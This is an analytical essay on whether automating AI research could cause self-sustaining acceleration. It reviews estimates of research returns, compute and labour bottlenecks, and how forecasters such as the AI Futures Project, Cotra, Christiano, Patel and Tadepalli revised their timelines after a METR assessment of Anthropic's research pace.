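Ideas get harder to find in both versions. But with the higher r, each doubling of the number of AI researchers raises the work needed for the next doubling by only half. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop this before then.

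Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Forethought calculates that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, AI software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

In practice, companies would keep buying chips. If the number of chips that run AI researchers also grows at the rate n, then βg = λ(g + n), and for r below 1 the growth rate settles at rn/(1 − r). That is 1/(1 − r) times the rate that human researchers would reach if their effort grew at the rate n, or twice the rate for r = 0.5 and five times for r = 0.8. The feedback loop can therefore produce a lasting increase in the pace of progress even when r is below 1. The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic could be an example, so it doesn't show that r is above 1.

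### Estimates of r

When effort grows steadily, r is the growth rate of algorithms divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data. The best data in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent computing time and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran. For other software, it had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing relevant papers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) extended the method to language models, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applied it to the cost of running AI models.

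| What improved | Estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Forethought, citing Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Forethought, citing Epoch AI |
| Language models, with papers as the measure of effort | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
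| Language models, with OpenAI's staff and compute as the measure | About 0.95 | – | Ho and Whitfill's growth rates |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

The two rows for language models show how much r depends on the way effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that OpenAI's research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year while algorithms became three times as efficient, which puts r just below 1. Measuring effort by the number of papers about language gives nearly twice that. Both measures leave out relevant work. A count of language papers misses the computer vision research that inspired a technique the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, relies on. OpenAI's inputs exclude academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

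Several of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run, but the computer vision figure measures how much computation it takes to train a model. The two may improve at similar rates, but nobody has good evidence that they do.

A deeper problem is that Jones designed the model for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, whereas automated AI research could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts almost instant progress. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. The model also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI, although infinite copies of GPT-2 would be of little use in research.

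Forethought thinks most of these estimates are too low because they leave out gains made after a model's initial training and gains that let AI do new things. It thinks each might double r, which raises its best guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowers the range to 0.5–2 because the past improvements happened while computing power was growing. These adjustments are guesses about effects that nobody has measured, and the final range includes both fading and accelerating progress.

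Outside software, diminishing returns are often much steeper. Epoch AI cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that estimates r at about 0.32 for the US economy, which means that doubling productivity takes nearly nine times as much cumulative research. Epoch AI's own replication gives 0.25. But ideas have also become harder to find in computer hardware, and Davidson has estimated r there at about 7, though Forethought says this may be somewhat too high. So the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself rule out continuing acceleration.

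### Whether AI labour can replace compute

Real researchers, unlike the imaginary ones in Forethought's example, also need compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

A simple way to account for the compute that experiments need is to multiply r by labour's weight in research. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, so labour's weight is one-third. Progress then accelerates on constant compute only if r exceeds 3, and all their central estimates are below that. Redwood Research uses a weight of 0.55, which lowers the threshold to 1.8, and the higher estimate for language models just exceeds that.

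This calculation assumes that labour keeps the same weight however abundant it becomes. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute indefinitely. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits progress, and when σ is 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute.

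In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used two models to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. But in the other, which accounts for the rising demands of experiments at the scale of leading AI models, σ is about 0, meaning that labour can barely substitute for compute.

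The results conflict because the two models differ on whether useful experiments must grow along with leading models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If useful experiments stay the same size, researchers can run about 3.3 times as many each year. The number falls by about a quarter each year if experiments have to grow as fast as leading models.

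Small experiments are sometimes enough. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computation needed to repeat an experiment. But if companies use the savings to train stronger models, a full-scale experiment still takes as much computation as before.

Training a leading model also often takes months, and a feedback loop can't run faster than its slowest step. Forethought replies that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain to improve the model. Training time would then be a delay rather than a permanent limit, provided that such large gains keep coming.

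Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill propose a better test, which would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make. Until someone does this at a large enough scale, forecasters can defend almost any view of how far AI labour can replace compute.

### Limits on money, chips and power

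The supply of compute is growing quickly, which helps both training and research, but it can't grow at this rate for long. According to Todd, the price of computing has historically fallen by about 30% a year. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and prices keep falling at that rate, spending has to grow 2.3-fold a year. An industry that spent $500 billion in one year would have to spend about $33 trillion five years later, roughly the annual output of the United States. Prices may not keep falling that fast, either. Todd found that the price of renting chips rose by 30% in four months in early 2026.

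Power could become scarce sooner than money, since companies can raise funds faster than they can build power stations. Research staff can't keep growing at recent rates either. Headcount at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and even doubling every year would turn 5,000 people into 160,000 in five years.

In the growth model, if r is 1 and research effort goes from tripling every year to growing by 50% a year, algorithms eventually improve by 50% a year instead of threefold. Training compute would also grow more slowly, slowing overall progress further. AI would have to make up for both slowdowns before it could cause any further acceleration. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who doubt that AI poses extreme risks hold a similar view of science in general, expecting automation to speed it up modestly or just keep it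 from stagnating.

Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. This second feedback loop could sustain acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. But it is slower because it depends on factories and power stations. On the view Cotra calls "slow takeoff", AI improves itself at an accelerating rate only once automation extends to the physical production of everything AI needs. Even on this view, the world changes beyond recognition within years of AI being able to do all scientists' intellectual work.

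### Research that only people can do

Research could also end up waiting for the tasks that AI can't do. Tadepalli models AI research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research output can't exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers could produce alone. Here σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. With Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, while automating 90% allows about 370-fold. If every task is indispensable (σ = 0), the limits are only twofold and tenfold.

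The share of AI research work that AI can do is rising quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led over 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. Even if "led" meant full automation, 26% would allow at most a 2.2-fold increase in Tadepalli's main case. The remaining 74% therefore matters far more than how fast AI does its part.

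Tadepalli finds that acceleration on constant compute requires two things. AI must learn new tasks quickly enough, because otherwise people hold up the research. Its efficiency must also improve quickly enough, because spreading the same chips over more tasks adds no labour. The estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table above, and Tadepalli's equivalent figure for new tasks is 3.45. Both exceed the critical value of 1. AI meets both requirements in 49% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out compute for experiments.

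The figure for new tasks seems too optimistic. It depends on AI being able to do every task shorter than its time horizon, and on an estimate, based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. But METR needs tasks that it can time and score, and other work, such as choosing a research direction or noticing that a result makes no sense, may stay difficult for AI however short the task. The efficiency figure is also uncertain, because estimates of how quickly AI gets more efficient range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

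Patel thinks judgement matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mostly want ideas that make training cheaper or models better, and they can measure whether an idea does so. AI has already solved famous mathematical problems through persistence and by combining ideas from different fields, so similar methods could achieve a lot in AI research.

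One reader objected that choosing what to measure is the hard part, because a model can learn to score well on a bad measure without becoming more useful. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that developers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This is a good answer for pretraining but a weaker one for abilities that nobody knows how to score. Measuring an idea's effect on a leading model also takes a great deal of computation, so the supply of computing power would still limit experiments.

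Data may be another obstacle. Ho and Whitfill suggest that an explosion driven by software is less likely if past progress came mostly from better data. Patel and a Princeton student compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. But the datasets improved mainly through better filtering and better machine-generated text. Machine learning researchers do that work, so AI might take it over along with the rest of their job.

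### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, rather than after full automation. They multiply r, which they take to be about 1, by the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities and by the effect of those capabilities on the productivity of AI research. On the ECI, a 2.7-fold gain in effective compute is worth about 6.5 points. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so each point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

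They put the actual figure at about 9% per ECI point since the launch of coding agents. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that compounds to a 3.3-fold gain in research productivity each year, compared with sevenfold for 15%. The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs for the speed-up to compound. If it stayed at that strength and other inputs kept growing, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without it.

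The 9% is a rough figure based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports are often too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining later. Their value for r may also be out of date. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and algorithms aren't improving faster to match, r is below 1 and the loop is weaker than it looks.

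The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation in training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then takes 55% of the original computation, but further improvements to that process can't bring the total below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, and so to cause "growth spurts". A year or two of rapid acceleration would be hard to distinguish from the start of self-sustaining acceleration.

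### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, both think a drastic acceleration within a few years is likely enough that society needs a plan for it. Patel, who hosted their discussion in November 2026, had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

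Erdil said he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which compute and real-world data stay roughly constant while better AI uses them far more efficiently to make still better AI. The loop continues for many orders of magnitude before fading, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher estimate. He said Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil also led the study behind the chess estimate of 0.83.

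Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate all of AI research soon, slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly as a result. Automation and acceleration must each be likely for the chance of both to exceed 50%. For example, if full automation within three years has an 80% chance, the chance that a drastic acceleration follows has to be at least 63%.

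They disagree about whether better software can keep accelerating progress without more compute. In the growth model, this requires r to be above 1 even after allowing for experiments, and to stay there through many doublings. Someone could therefore accept Kokotajlo's date for automated research and still agree with Erdil about what follows. If r is only 0.6 after that allowance and the supply of chips keeps growing, full automation makes algorithms improve about 2.5 times as fast as they would with human researchers, but doesn't cause an explosion.

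How long r could stay above 1 depends on how much room for improvement remains. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden assume that AI software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before reaching its limits, or 20 to 53 doublings. Forethought sees no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability. It expects that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take far more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood. That suggests many improvements remain to be found, but not that they would be easy to find.

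The published estimates make Erdil's lower probability easier to defend. The best-measured value of r is below 1, and allowing for experiments lowers all the estimates. But they mostly measure how efficiently AI can do existing work. Tadepalli acknowledges that they leave out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any person, and such an explosion is an important part of the AI Futures Project's forecasts. If such AI could choose much better experiments, it would need fewer of them, and historical data on human researchers would be a poor guide to how fast it could progress.

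## How beliefs about acceleration have moved forecasts

Forecasters can turn a measured speed into a date by choosing a time horizon that would count as arrival and calculating how long the doublings will take. For example, if the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May 2026, and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 125-fold, or almost exactly seven doublings. That would take 49 months at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, and 28 months at one every four months, which is close to the pace since 2023.

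The doubling time could also keep shrinking. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

months. With T = 4 and q = 0.9, the horizon reaches a working year in 21 months.

| Doubling time | Months to a working year | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Always 7 months | 49 | Never |
| 4 months, then 10% longer each time | 38 | Never |
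| Always 4 months | 28 | Never |
| 4 months, then 5% shorter each time | 24 | 80 |
| 4 months, then 10% shorter each time | 21 | 40 |
| 4 months, then 20% shorter each time | 16 | 20 |

### Why the horizon becomes infinite

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon passes one working year after 21 months and 125 working years after 31 months. It passes every finite length within 40 months, because the formula above approaches 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months as n grows.

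That result depends on the doubling time shrinking forever, which no data can show. Even the first few reductions would be hard to detect. Starting from a doubling time of four months, three doublings take 10.8 months if each is 10% shorter than the last, and 12 months if the doubling time stays constant. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, which ranged from 3.5 to 5.3 months. Something also has to cause each reduction, and the curve leaves out limits on chips, money and the time that experiments take. AI Futures Project counts disagreement over the shape of such curves among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because it leads to vastly different dates.

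There is still a reason to expect some upward bend in the time-horizon trend. Cotra observed in March 2026 that long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, much as a hundred-question school maths test is a hundred thirty-second tasks. If every long project were like that, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough to hand out the pieces might take two months. On this view, each doubling of the time horizon could be easier than the last without the horizon ever becoming infinite.

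The starting point for forecasts is uncertain too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon about 20 times higher on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, it puts the horizon at a half to a third of its length on METR's tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20-fold increase takes about 17 months and a threefold increase about six. The choice of tasks can therefore move the forecast date by nearly two years, even if the assumed rate of progress stays the same.

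### The AI Futures Project in April

The AI Futures Project has published its assumptions along with its dates, so it is possible to see what moved them. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. (Superintelligence usually means AI much better than people at almost everything.) They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. The group's forecasts now use three milestones:

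| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

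At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In April they moved these dates to mid 2028 and mid 2030 because of changes listed in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year of work instead of three.

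Of the two changes, only the shorter doubling time is a belief about the speed of progress. The lower requirement reduces how much further AI has to go. Assuming a constant doubling time, we can roughly estimate how much each change shortened the forecast. The best 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours, so reaching three working years would take 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one working year reduces that to 42 months. By this estimate, the shorter doubling time accounts for 18 of the 24 months saved, and the lower requirement for the other six.

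Some of the speedup came from METR's revised set of tasks rather than from newer models. Counting 42 months from April 2026 gives late 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's new median. Most of that difference probably arises because progress in the group's model can speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

### A method based on uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways of dating the automated coder that don't use time horizons. Their favourite extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now U, doubles its excess every D months and has to reach V, the wait is

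D × log₂[(V − 1)/(U − 1)].

In August, Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was then 2, that the automated coder requires an uplift of 20, and that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so these guesses imply that the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

This method's result depends less on how the milestone is defined. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. But the result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo took 1.04, the lower figure from METR's second trial of AI coding tools, as roughly a lower bound. The calculation gives 44 months instead of 21 with that value, and 13 months with 4, the figure from Anthropic's April staff survey.

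The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. But the 1.25x was a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, and the 4x was a geometric mean from a different survey. When uplift is close to 1x, a small error in it also causes a large error in the excess. If the first figure had been 1.5x, the excess would have grown sixfold instead of twelvefold.

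The other new method extrapolates the leading company's revenue. In the past, revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, but the group expected this growth to slow and assumed five- to sevenfold growth a year. Horizons, uplift and revenue all gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. I would be cautious about that agreement, because the group concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views when choosing the inputs.

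Lifland and Brendan Halstead used the same model and the same evidence, and still reached quite different dates:

| Automated coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland set his own dates later than the model's to account for possible data shortages and mistakes in the model. An earlier model's forecast for a similar milestone was December 2028, when his own median was 2030. By August, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

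The group also checks its 2025 scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the estimate was raised to about 75% in July. At 75%, events take a third longer than in the scenario. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timelines, had argued for a much longer delay in *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025). It expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Progress so far has been closer to the shorter forecast, though superhuman coders have not yet arrived.

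### The revision after METR's assessment

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

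All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave chances of 35% to 65% that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The headline milestone had changed from the automated coder to the superhuman researcher, which is harder to reach, so the revision was larger than it looks.

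They used several methods, and comparing them shows how much of the revision depends on compounding.

| Method | Further speed-up from automation? | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's research taste in a straight line | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | No | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating self-reported uplift | No | Mid 2028 |
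| Extrapolating the uplift gained per ECI point | Uplift per point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x | Yes | February 2027 |

Research taste is roughly the skill of choosing good experiments. Extrapolating it at the recent pace is enough to revise the forecast to 2027, even without compounding. The full model's date is five to seven months earlier, partly because of compounding and partly because the runs that match 1.7x usually start with better research taste.

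The February date deserves the most suspicion. The authors ran their model with many combinations of inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Those runs were rare, so the date rests on extreme results from a model that had just failed to predict the present. When the authors also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the runs that met both conditions than in most of those that matched only the November figure.

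Filtering on 1.7x also treats METR's central estimate as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Suppose a forecaster's own model had a median of 1.2x and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7x. Treating METR's range as an 80% interval and weighting the two estimates by their uncertainty gives a speed-up of between 1.3x and 1.4x. Someone who thinks the model was wrong should stay closer to 1.7x, and the authors spent part of their post explaining why it was wrong. How far to trust a surprising measurement over one's own model is a judgement, and it affects the forecast date as much as any trend does.

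### Cotra's forecasts

Cotra considered METR's assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra also wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A simple calculation shows how a doubled pace can lead to such a date. Suppose Anthropic's pace rose smoothly from 1 to 2 over the past year, and that each additional year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, raises the pace by the same percentage. The pace t years from now is then

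2/(1 − t).

The pace doubles in six months, doubles again in the next three, and becomes infinite after one year. Like the time horizon, it can't really become infinite, but it would reach 16 times the old pace after ten and a half months.

The argument is weakest where it relies on a smooth rise in the pace of progress. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 fit a straight line fairly well, which suggests that the pace jumped and then held steady. The argument also needs a labour uplift of about 10x, which Cotra called "very uncertain". She had not seen the redacted evidence on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

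Cotra's own record shows the risk of extrapolating too cautiously. In January she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She had started from Opus 4.5's five hours, calculated that the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20, and added a little in case the faster recent trend was real. Seven weeks later she expected more than 100 hours. By then, Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person over eight hours.

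By November, the best public model could reportedly finish tasks that take people about 40 hours. That is well above her January median but well below 100 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so neither comparison is exact.

Most other forecasters made the same kind of mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This weakens the case for dismissing the November forecasts because of who made them. It doesn't show that those forecasts are still too slow, since many forecasters have now adopted the faster pace.

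### Christiano and Patel

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He spoke as a private citizen in an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His argument relies on compounding. He is quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, as reasoning that AI development is increasingly automated, and that automation could rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into it.

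Dwarkesh Patel's revision had more to do with how AI might reach superintelligence. In June 2025, he emphasised that AI systems could not learn on the job as people do, and expected early, broken versions of this ability to appear before a full solution (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Early in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November, he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible.

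Patel still thinks that AI's weakness at learning on the job makes it less useful in most work. But AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours, even though it couldn't invent new fields or ask deep questions. That persuaded him that AI could automate AI research while still being poor at most other jobs, and that faster research would then fix its remaining weaknesses. He imagines one year bringing as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

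METR's result supported this view, but Patel had already been changing his mind for three months. His case shows that a forecast can change a lot without any new estimate of how fast AI is progressing, if the forecaster decides that the hard part no longer has to come first.

### Reasons for not moving

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people revised their forecasts too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but became less comfortable with them as he thought about what they implied.

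His first objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. Someone who expects that step to be slow because it needs data from outside AI research learns nothing about it from METR's study of one company's research. This seems right, though Christiano answers that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that people could hardly compete with. His answer depends on how well skills transfer, which METR's figures don't measure.

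Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. Redwood Research's model implies that if Anthropic's compute for experiments had grown to twice its usual trend, that alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. The uplift from AI needed to explain the rest also seems too large. In the same model, a company whose researchers work seven times as fast because of AI should rather lose 91% of its experiment compute, or fire 98% of its researchers, than lose the AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

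OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies an uplift of only about 1.3x, enough to speed up overall progress by 10–12%. These figures leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. He expects the true uplift to be a little higher. If researchers can judge such trades, their answers are good evidence that AI's recent contribution at OpenAI was modest. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose internal models and working habits may differ.

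Tadepalli also argues that if better internal AI gave Anthropic and OpenAI a growing advantage in research, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Instead, its latest Gemini models have largely closed the gap in publicly released models. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still be behind internally. Catching up can also be easier than leading, since followers know which approaches have worked.

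In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating until it produces superintelligence. METR's result is evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, on which extra research labour hardly helps. It doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute would stop the speed-up only once progress was several times faster than today. He thinks the evidence "could still go either way" and is less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

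Others revised their forecasts less because they already expected something like METR's result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that much of the change in forecasts in November came from people catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

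### How the same speed-up gives different dates

These forecasters could all accept that Anthropic's pace has doubled and still disagree by more than a decade. The table assumes they accept the doubling and shows how many years remain under different beliefs about what happens next. Each column is a different view of how far AI still has to go, measured in years of progress at the old pace. The compounding rows use the formula from Cotra's case above.

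| What happens to the doubled pace | 4 years to go at the old pace | 10 years to go | 30 years to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts one more year, then returns to the old pace | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| It holds | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| It compounds up to ten times the old pace, then holds | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| It compounds without limit | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If progress compounds without limit, superintelligence arrives within about a year, even for someone who thought it was 30 years away. A person who believes in strong compounding can therefore be confident about the date while being very unsure how far AI has to go. If the pace stays constant, the date depends on that distance more than anything else, so a person who doubts strong compounding has to estimate it, which has proved very hard in surveys.

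Someone could accept METR's figure in full and still share Ege Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation, which Patel reports. If the doubled pace holds, a 2040 date implies that about 27 years of progress remained at the old pace. Erdil is also forecasting a more distant milestone than the AI Futures Project, whose top-expert-dominating AI covers only cognitive tasks.

For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
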